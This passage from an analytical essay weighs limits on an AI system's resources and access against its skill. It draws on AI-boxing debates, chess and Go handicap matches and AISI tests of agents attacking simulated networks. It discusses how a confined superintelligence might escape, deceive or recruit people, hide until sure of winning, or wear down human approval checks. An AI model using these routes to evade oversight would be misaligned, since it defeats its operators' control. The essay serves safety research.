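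Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a system with limited data can draw only limited conclusions. He agrees that there is a limit, because one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But half a megabyte could in principle single out one possibility among 2^4,194,304, and people use data far less efficiently than that. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

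That claim is weaker than it first appears, because Yudkowsky grants that Newton's theory might still be the leading hypothesis. The two theories predict practically the same fall, so three frames could not show which is right, and a system would have to act on a guess or get more data. Evidence for the claim is also thin. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a 2009 discussion, participants considered a program that had found physical laws in measurements. One participant objected that the program's designers had told it to look for conserved quantities and had chosen the situation because that advice would work there. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied and agreed that the program did not support his claims about superintelligence.

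The difference in speed is the more important part of the story for caps. The humans live through half a billion years in those three alien days, so they think roughly 60 billion times as fast as their captors. The aliens had set no effective cap on compute. With only three days to think, the humans would not have finished receiving the first picture. Their escape also depended on a network connection, laboratories that would make molecules to order and someone to mix the vials, all affordances that a cap could remove.

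The parable is more persuasive about limits on information. An operator who hopes to keep a system ignorant of human psychology has to account for what the system could infer from a few conversations, and a model trained on a large part of human writing has already learned about psychology from that text.

### Means that take time to acquire

Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that this line of thought misplaces the danger, which lies more in a system's means of acting than in its intelligence. Sotos distinguishes a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, from its peripheral systems, which are actuators such as weapons, laboratories and channels of communication. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus, which he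 could not have done from Switzerland without that apparatus. Snakes have tiny brains and kill about 100,000 people a year.

Sotos thinks Bostrom's pessimism encourages people to give up on protecting peripheral systems. A superintelligence need not be all-seeing, or invulnerable from the moment it becomes superintelligent. If its plan requires radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, those transmitters will not exist for some time, however brilliant the plan. Sotos calls this delay a vulnerability window, during which people may still be able to stop the superintelligence.

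This is a good argument against instant takeover by a system that lacks the physical means. But the window for responding is useful only if people know they need to respond. They would have no reason to if the system's purchases looked like ordinary business, which would be one of Carlsmith's undetectable strategies. Caps on money and action bandwidth help because they lengthen the window whether or not anyone notices the plan.

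There is no window if the means already exist. Sotos stresses that people have already built several systems capable of ending civilization. He also notes that many networks that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without the kind of safeguards that protect nuclear weapons. He proposes securing those systems against everyone, which would protect against human attackers even if no superintelligence ever appeared.

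### Counting a superintelligence as so many people

Sotos supports his priorities with a calculation. Suppose that N people are able to end civilization, that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year, and that they act independently. The chance that civilization survives for y years is then

(1 − P)^(N × y).

The median lifespan L is the number of years at which this chance falls to one half:

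L = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.693 / (N × P).

With 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance, N × P is 0.003 and the median lifespan is 231 years. If a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist appears, N rises to 3,001 and the median falls by 231/3,001 of a year, or 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours.

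A superintelligence might be much more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos accounts for this by counting it as many people, so an actor with 100 times the usual P counts as 100 biologists. The approximation works well as long as no single P exceeds about 0.1. He considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which counts as 50,000 people.

Putting that number back into his first example reverses the conclusion. The world then has the equivalent of 53,000 biologists, and its median lifespan falls from 231 years to about 13. Another of Sotos's examples shows that a single dangerous actor can matter far more than thousands of others. If 2,755 very rich people and families each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the median would be 251 years, but if just one of them had a 15% chance, it would be 4.2 years.

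Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the ability to end civilization are a more immediate prospect than murderous software. He counts about 180,000 people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had the ability, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it, civilization's median lifespan would be 3.8 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by only about ten months. But on those figures, civilization had a 14% chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. It did last, which suggests that far fewer people have the ability or that they are much less likely to use it. Sotos describes this part of the essay as speculative.

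Under the formula, a superintelligence also seems unimportant only when the world is already very dangerous. If better safeguards cut the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30, the median lifespan would be about 23,000 years, and one more actor of the same kind would shorten it by about 745 years. The better people followed Sotos's advice about peripheral systems, the more an additional actor with access to those systems would matter.

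The assumption of independence fails in a scenario that Sotos takes from Bostrom, in which a superintelligence raises other people's P by recruiting or deceiving them into becoming accomplices. If it raised P tenfold for each of the 3,000 biologists, the median would drop from 231 years to 23, before counting anything the superintelligence did itself. Copies of one AI system would not be independent either, since if one had harmful aims, the others probably would too. Dependence can also reduce the risk, because a single good defence, such as a fast way of making vaccines, lowers P for everyone.

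Treating a superintelligence as some number of people causes no problem in the arithmetic, but someone has to choose the number. Sotos argues that, for any given peripheral system, people with specialised software already pose a threat similar to the one a superintelligence would pose. The kind of threat may be similar, but it does not follow that the two would succeed equally often. Sotos gives good reasons to reduce B in H(s, B), but does not estimate how fast harm rises with s.

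### Whether superhuman planning pays

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superhuman intelligence would add little to a scheme that depends on years of moves and counter-moves. In their view, the real world is chaotic, so forecasting takes more skill as the horizon lengthens, and beyond some point no amount of skill does better than simple rules of thumb. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as engineering. They consider the relevant contest to be between an AI system with long-term goals and people who use AI systems with only short-term goals.

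Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish men's cognitive scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this to suggest that long-horizon jobs depend less on the abilities such tests measure. But among the chief executives, the average score rises with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest. The scores also cover only humans, so they are weak evidence about a system far above the human range.

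Chaos is a bigger obstacle to prediction than to control. A sailor can't forecast the waves an hour ahead but can hold a course by constantly correcting it. Similarly, a system that can act often and see the results may not need a long forecast. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that a controller needs a minimum flow of observations to keep a chaotic process under control. A system that sends one message a day and rarely learns the result would have to plan far ahead, which is where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least. Their argument therefore seems stronger for a restricted system than for an unrestricted one.

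Some harms need no long plan. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, and a successful attack may take minutes. They propose prevention, since people with AI tools could greatly extend the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. They are more dismissive about manipulation, arguing that a person's greater intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone. The comparison is not very reassuring, since dogs are hard to persuade partly because they can't follow what people tell them.

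### Limiting power without solving alignment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit that power without first solving alignment. They recommend familiar methods from security and safety engineering, such as giving software only the access its task requires.

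Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also argue that superhuman cognitive performance alone is not enough to show that a system is dangerous. But they add two qualifications that weaken the case for relying on limited power. Operators may widen a system's access over time, and an organisation that depends on a system may have no workable alternative to it, even if it keeps the authority to switch it off.

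Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore depends partly on whether institutions will keep their limits in place, which is easier to judge from the record of deployed systems than by argument. It also faces Carlsmith's problem that an engineer who gives a system only the access its task requires still has to know what else that access makes possible.

### What a system with almost no affordances is good for

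If operators cared only about safety, they could give a system no affordances, but then it would be useless. Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that the system cannot use to manipulate people but that still carries information important enough to affect larger events.

A channel wide enough to single out something very valuable can also single out something very harmful. To pick out the best of a billion candidate drugs, a system has to send about 30 bits, and in the one-in-a-billion example the counting bound stops giving any guarantee at about the same number.

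*Relevant limited AI* considers a system that avoids this problem but gives people very little information. People choose a theorem, and the system tries to write a formal proof of it. An automatic checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, then discards the proof. The proof can be any length, but people receive only that one bit. If the checker is sound, they can trust a 1 even when the system is hostile. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* would extend the idea to other mathematically specified problems with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger prover and is very likely to catch a false claim.

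People still have to think of the theorem. If the system could suggest theorems worth proving, its suggestions would be a second, much wider channel. *Relevant limited AI* accepts that a proof-writing system of this kind might be containable, but objects that nobody has a plan for using it to save the world.

That standard is demanding because Arbital's writers want a system that would help prevent a catastrophe from other, less restricted AI systems. A reply in *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* argues that even a box that held forever would not stop someone else from building an unsafe AI without one. This seriously limits what caps can achieve for the world as a whole, but not their effect on the systems they constrain. Many systems are also worth having even if they could not help prevent such a catastrophe. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter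 on oracles, gives calculators as an example of narrow superintelligent oracles that already exist.

A confined prover may be more useful than Arbital allows, because the statement that a program meets its specification is itself a theorem. People could write security software and have an untrusted system prove it correct, which would give them some of the superhuman help Carlsmith thinks they need. The proofs would cover only what the specification mentions, and it would probably not mention stray radio signals or staff who can be deceived.

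### Capping some abilities and leaving others free

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests another way to keep a system useful, which is to make it strong in the abilities its work requires and weak in those that would be dangerous in combination with them. An assistant that searches for new drugs would need to understand the scientific literature, search through possible molecules and design laboratory tests. It would lack a good model of human psychology and the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a simple automatic system would review each experiment before it ran.

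The designers of every such system would have to establish how large its effects could be and how reliably people could interrupt them, inside and outside its domain. To do this, they need to understand the domain well. Mateusz therefore rules out fully automating alignment research, because people still understand it poorly and a mistake could be disastrous. The main example of an existing system that fits the description is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

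The proposal depends on whether abilities can be separated. As evidence that they can, Mateusz pointed to models from early 2025 that could answer doctoral-level questions but not play perfect tic-tac-toe. Those gaps were accidents of training, and later models have closed many of them, so they are weak evidence that designers could keep a chosen gap open. In humans, dyslexia and dyscalculia can impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact, but people who do well on one kind of cognitive test also tend to do well on others. One commenter on the proposal doubted that anyone yet knows how to produce excellent reasoning in a narrow domain without also producing general reasoning.

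Mateusz discusses, without necessarily endorsing, a proposal to train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker system would translate its output into English only if it concerned medical research. The scientific AI would have to trick the translator before it could trick a person, and if it escaped, its Sumerian would be easy to spot online. The language barrier would presumably not last long against a system that can learn a great deal from a little data.

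Carlsmith points out that the approach fails by definition for a full superintelligence, since such a system greatly exceeds people at every cognitive task. It could still matter how good the system is at hacking or persuasion compared with the AI systems defending against it. In his essay, Sotos says he fears narrow biological software most, because people with harmful aims would supply whatever abilities it lacks. A drug-discovery system with no understanding of psychology might never scheme against its operators but could still help one of them make a weapon.

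### Whether people can list the routes

These writers mostly agree that a fully isolated system can do little harm and that a superintelligence with free use of the internet could do a great deal. They disagree mainly about the caps in between, and specifically about whether people can list the routes from a permitted action to a harmful outcome without understanding the world as well as the system does.

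Defenders don't have to foresee every strategy if they can find a point that every strategy must pass through. The defender in Carlsmith's museum example can't list every possible theft, but he could move the painting to a vault with one door and watch that door. This works only if he is right that there is no other way in.

Better knowledge of physics opens a new route out of confinement only when the means to use it are at hand. A 10th-century jailer who shut a prisoner in a windowless stone cell would have been certain that no message could pass through the walls, because he knew nothing of radio. His ignorance would have done no harm, since even a prisoner who understood radio perfectly could not have made a transmitter out of straw. Computers are less secure than the cell in this respect, because they contain many components that give off radio waves. But not every physical connection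 is usable. *Real is rich* gives the example of a pebble, whose gravity pulls very slightly on the moon but gives nobody any control over it.

How far people can trust their list of the routes an AI might take therefore depends on how well they understand what those routes run through. For a sandboxed system without a rich output channel, the routes run mostly through hardware, which people understand fairly well. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a sandbox is nearer 20% or 80%. Software is harder, although formal proofs can cover a well-specified program. Human psychology is the worst case, because it is complicated and much of it is unknown, and the ways people have already found to exploit it were often surprising. Board games between unequal players can test how much skill makes up for missing resources, but they can't test how far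 to trust such a list, because the rules of a game specify every route in advance.

The list also has to cover combinations of affordances. An email account lets a system ask strangers for favours and a bank account lets it make payments, but with both it can hire people.

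## Handicap matches: how much skill makes up for fewer resources

Badly mismatched chess players can still have a close game if the stronger one gives odds, which means starting without a piece. A chess engine that gives queen odds is much like an AI system under a cap, because it has fewer resources than its opponent and must make up the difference with skill. Its score against a given person is a simple version of achieved harm, H(s, B), where s is the engine's playing strength and the cap B is the missing pieces. People can measure how much material a difference in skill is worth by trying different handicaps until the results are even.

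Chess also has a good scale for skill. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has an expected score, counting a draw as half a point, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 200-point Elo lead has an expected score of about 76%, and a player with a 400-point lead has about 91%. International masters are usually rated around 2400, the best human players above 2800, and the best engines about 3500.

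### A strong engine without its queen

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports a 2023 experiment in which the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. On equal terms, titotal could expect to win roughly one game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it started without its two bishops, they split four games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to get a win. When it started without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

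titotal succeeded by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A full set is then worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30, so titotal began with 30% more material than Stockfish. Once both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left for setting traps. An extra rook was less useful because rooks spend the opening stuck in the corners. By the time the rook could come into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

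titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared a war between humanity and a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too great for intelligence to overcome, but accepted that chess could not show how great it would have to be elsewhere. Real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side.

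A chess engine with only a king can't win, so some handicap is large enough to offset its skill. Finding how large it must be is harder, and the answer depends partly on the weaker player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If caps on an AI's resources work similarly, the same cap protects skilled operators much better than careless ones.

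The limit also depends on the engine, and Stockfish was a poor choice for finding it. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so its search does little to favor the moves that a person would find hard to answer.

### Engines trained for the handicap

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that when giving odds, even the best engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000. Volunteers then adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, for odds games. Kaufman, who tunes the resulting bots and runs them on home computers, describes this work.

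Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. After about a year, members of the group began to train separate networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. Each network trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela started with pieces missing, usually against networks that imitated human play, so it could learn which moves people tend to miss.

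The next large gain came from changing how Leela looks ahead. An ordinary search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and the longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Eventually it rejects every trap that a perfect opponent would see through. Joshi's version stops refining the opponent's replies after examining them a small number of times, then samples from that early, fallible set while it continues to improve Leela's own moves.

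Joshi tested the ordinary and modified searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. At 800 positions per move, the ordinary search won 35% of its games and the modified one won 58%. At 20,000 positions per move, the ordinary search fell to 25% and the modified one rose to 82%. Extra computation therefore helped the engine only when it had a suitable model of a weaker opponent. Against people online, the modified search raised the engine's rating by about 150 points.

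### Results against masters and grandmasters

The strictest test was on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players played the bots for prize money at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

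Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. This gives it a performance rating of 2321, meaning that a player rated 2321 would be expected to score as well against the same opponents. Against players with any master title, its performance rating was 2417. Most of its opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their official ratings rise, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

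The same bot did even better when people had less time. In games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Moving from long games to blitz usually lowers the quality of human play by about 500 points, so the Leela Chess Zero project suggests that a handicap makes thinking time matter more. A cap on action bandwidth might help operators for a similar reason.

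Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played three matches against the bots in 2025. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which allows about a minute per player. At knight odds in blitz, he won 1 game, drew 2 and lost 13. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) noted that this was much better than the results of other top-50 players, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

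Nakamura then tried rook odds and lost by 9.5 to 4.5, with two wins and five draws. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The usual piece values are misleading here because they describe endgames. At the start of a game against these bots, Kaufman puts a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at only 4 and a queen at 8. This agrees with titotal's experience of the rook in the corner, since a resource is worth little until its holder can use it.

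In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a bot over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was above 2700, won 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, even though volunteers had trained its network for rook odds rather than for this handicap. A second challenge, at odds of two knights, opened later that month, and Kaufman expected it would again take one of the world's strongest blitz players to win.

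For long games, Kaufman estimates that rook odds make an even match for an international master rated about 2400, and knight odds for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. In blitz, he thinks people can need close to an international master's strength to break even at queen odds. Yet titotal, rated 1100, won about 90% of games at queen odds against Stockfish. The time limits probably explain some of that difference, but much of it must come from training the engine for the handicap, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human when titotal played it. An ordinary engine's results at a handicap are therefore a poor guide to how an engine of similar strength could do after training for that handicap, and the same may well be true of AI systems under caps.

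Results at knight odds also show fairly directly that the value of an extra knight to the human side fell sharply as engines improved. titotal mentions a grandmaster who had won about 80% of knight-odds games against Komodo, an earlier engine. In 2024, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler reviewed a month of Leela's online knight-odds games and found that it had scored about 92% of the points against opponents with an average rating of 2389. A year later, top-50 grandmasters were scoring 4%. The time limits differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

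### How far to trust the online results

The bots had played more than a million online games by December 2025, but people choose whether to play, against which handicap and for how long. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs the results by handicap and suggests that they probably overstate Leela's strength by a couple of hundred rating points. People who start to win consistently tend to stop or take a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to hurry. One commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch.

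The prize events avoid some of these problems, but the 2026 challenge was played at blitz speed. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a chess programmer objected that people playing this fast make mistakes by simply overlooking things, and that such mistakes prove nothing. Kaufman replied that a performance rating from these games would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. The Jerusalem games are therefore the best single source of evidence, although 31 games leave a wide margin of error.

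Training greatly increased the material handicap that Leela can overcome, but it still loses when the handicap is large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat the bot when it had no bishops or knights. It took them about ten games and 40 minutes in all.

### Two stones in Go

Evidence from Go points partly in the other direction. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones before the opponent's first move. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played a match against KataGo, a Go program that is far stronger than any human on equal terms. He took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points, and The Korea Times reports that he won 2–1.

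Many experts had thought even one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts had suggested he might need six handicap stones. A few months earlier, the Go player xela (2026) had written in *Code Name* that he expected professionals to need three or four against AI. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two because he thought three would give him the advantage.

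Shin had advantages beyond his handicap stones. He had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse said the organisers also seem to have turned off KataGo's handicap mode. That mode uses a network trained in games where one copy of KataGo could look further ahead than the other, and it plays more aggressively against a weaker opponent.

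Morse compared the match with casual games in which professionals take two stones against another program, FineArt, with a minute for each move. FineArt wins about 90% of these games. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. As the best player in the world, Shin should do better than the average professional, but the long time limit, the serious preparation and KataGo's settings probably also helped. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones. The sponsors plan another match next year, and may let KataGo search during its opponent's turns and use its handicap mode.

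Shin's methods were much like titotal's. Before the match, he said he would avoid fighting and try to protect his 18 points. In the first game, KataGo replied in one corner with an odd move that Shin thought might have lost it a point. The move also made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost the game.

In the second game, Shin steered into one of the longest standard sequences in Go. He had memorised it, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he played more than 50 moves of it without error, which settled a quarter of the board. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* explains that this left KataGo with fewer variations to create later. KataGo's calculations did not account for the possibility that its opponent had learned the answers in advance, largely from studying KataGo. Shin won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by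 11.5, having given up only 7 points of his starting advantage. Morse thinks he gave up some of them deliberately to keep the position simple.

Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in these games. KataGo was much stronger at judging which of two complicated positions was better. When the board is settled, a player has fewer such judgments to get wrong.

Go also suggests why extra skill may eventually stop helping. Morse believes KataGo is already within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If so, even a perfect player could not give Shin many more stones than KataGo can. In a discussion started by Sorin (2019), *3 stones handicap against AI*, participants attributed to Shin the prediction that top professionals would never need four stones against any AI.

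One participant replied that an AI trained to provoke typical human mistakes could give a larger handicap than a perfect player could, and guessed that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". The results in chess support this distinction. A perfect player chooses moves that hold up against the best replies, and these aren't necessarily the moves that a particular person will answer badly. The harm ceiling H*(B) covers every possible agent, so it has to allow for one that exploits human mistakes. Measuring how close a system is to perfect play could therefore lead operators to underestimate how much room is left.

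### Limits on speed and vision in StarCraft

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so a machine can win partly by acting faster than people can. The paper *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a test for AI, reports that people normally take 30 to 300 actions a minute and that professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. Limiting a program's speed caps its action bandwidth.

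An early version of AlphaStar, a StarCraft program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played two of the world's top players in January 2019. Later that year, DeepMind tightened the limits on how often AlphaStar could act, with advice from the professional player Dario Wünsch. Boing Boing's *AI plays StarCraft II at "Grandmaster" level* (2019) reports that DeepMind also made AlphaStar view the game through a camera that shows only part of the map at a time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls these "professionally approved conditions".

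*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a version that, under these limits, reached the top league with each of the game's three races. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) puts it above 99.8% of ranked players. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that it was in the top 0.15% of the 90,000 players in its region, or roughly the best 135, but could not beat the very best.

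These limits removed a machine's advantages but didn't leave AlphaStar with less than a person has, so the result doesn't show how it would have done at a real disadvantage. The result also doesn't show how much the limits weakened AlphaStar, because DeepMind changed the training as well. It does show that a program can be better than almost all human players without superhuman speed. The number of actions allowed is a poor guide to how well each one is chosen. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step, so a single action could carry about 86 bits of information.

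### Complicating and simplifying

In chess, the side with an extra rook would win every time with perfect play. An engine that starts that far behind can therefore win or draw only if its opponent makes mistakes, and Leela plays largely in ways that make mistakes likely.

Leela avoids exchanging pieces. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is, because the same deficit is a larger share of a smaller army. Sadler observes that at odds, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often gives up another pawn or two to do this, even though it makes its position objectively worse. In the queen-for-knight games, it often closed the position so its opponents saw no way to make progress without giving material back.

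Leela beat humans in Jerusalem mostly by keeping the board so complicated that they eventually overlooked something masters can usually find with enough time. Few of the losses came from obvious blunders. One serious error would make the game close, and several small ones would then lose it. Kaufman checked the games with a program that scores each player's accuracy and found that nobody had won with a score below 97%, and that some had lost with scores of 90 to 92%.

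The five people who won in Jerusalem simplified into endgames they knew how to win. titotal and Shin also won largely by reducing what their opponents could do, and Shin gave up points to do it. Operators can similarly give up some of a system's usefulness by removing a tool whose effects they find hard to judge. These games suggest it is better to do this early, before the situation becomes complicated.

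Avoiding a loss is easier than winning. An amateur who posted in the discussion of Nakamura's matches drew 5 of his 14 blitz games at rook odds and lost the rest. In three draws that he published, he locked the position and moved his king or a knight back and forth until the game ended. Nakamura himself had drawn five. Operators who want to contain a system also don't have to defeat it. But Leela allows early draws because it treats its opponents as strong enough to score 50% at the odds, and a system with harmful aims might not settle for a stalemate.

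An extra rook also differs from many caps because a player has to keep making good decisions to benefit from it. The same is true of limits that rely on people to approve each message or check each purchase, and each decision gives a more skilful system another chance to get past them. A disconnected cable requires no further decisions as long as it stays disconnected.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

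An even result is a useful measure of skill but far too weak a standard of safety, because the stronger side still wins half the time. To hold an opponent's expected score to one in a thousand, a player needs a rating lead of about 1,200 points. Kaufman estimates that moving from knight odds to rook odds in long games is worth about 200 points, so getting from an even game to that level of safety would take about six more steps of that size. Each step may be worth more or less at larger handicaps, and the rating formula is crude for such wide gaps, but the margin would clearly have to be large.

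Both sides in a match also know that they are playing. Shin knew who his opponent was and could practise against a copy of it for months. A reader of titotal's essay objected that a rogue AI would hide until it was sure of winning, so people might never get to use their greater resources.

Practice can also favour the machine. The Leela bots learned from hundreds of thousands of games, and could lose any of them without consequence. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument that a confined AI would have little chance to practise against its overseers' countermeasures, and that a single failure might get it caught. This is a disadvantage, but the AI could still learn a lot about human mistakes elsewhere, as Leela did from networks that imitate people.

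The rules are an even greater difference. Leela could surprise Nakamura only with legal moves, all of which he could have listed himself. It could replace its missing rook only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board, where the pawn becomes a new piece. An AI system with a small budget and an internet connection may be able to earn money, borrow resources and persuade people to give it more, so its starting resources could be a much poorer guide to what it will have later.

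## Tests of AI agents given the same budget

Researchers can give the same task to one AI agent after another, with the same fixed budget in tokens or money. This budget is a handicap, like a missing queen in chess. But the agent works with real software, so nobody can list its possible moves in advance, whereas Nakamura could have listed Leela's. If the task is to attack a computer network and the model doesn't refuse, the score is close to a direct measurement of achieved harm, H(s, B), for one model and one budget.

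The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has run many such tests. The best known uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI first estimated this would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the people running the agents. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take a human about 6 of the 14 hours needed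 for the whole scenario. The remaining ten steps take roughly three times as long each, so step counts overstate how close a model is to finishing.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. A few months earlier, the best models had completed an average of fewer than 2 of that simulation's 7 steps.

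By July, four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) compares it with other models under the same limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI's earlier figures for that limit complete the picture:

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
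| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models as of July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The best average under an unchanged cap rose from 16 to 28.5 steps in about five months. This is erosion as defined earlier, at least within the simulation. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at the smaller budget and about 16 with ten times as many tokens. Mythos Preview averaged about six more than that at the larger budget. Two months of progress in models therefore added about as many steps as a tenfold increase in the budget, although AISI considers Mythos Preview an unusually large jump.

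### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately built a route through it. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no intended way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

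AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

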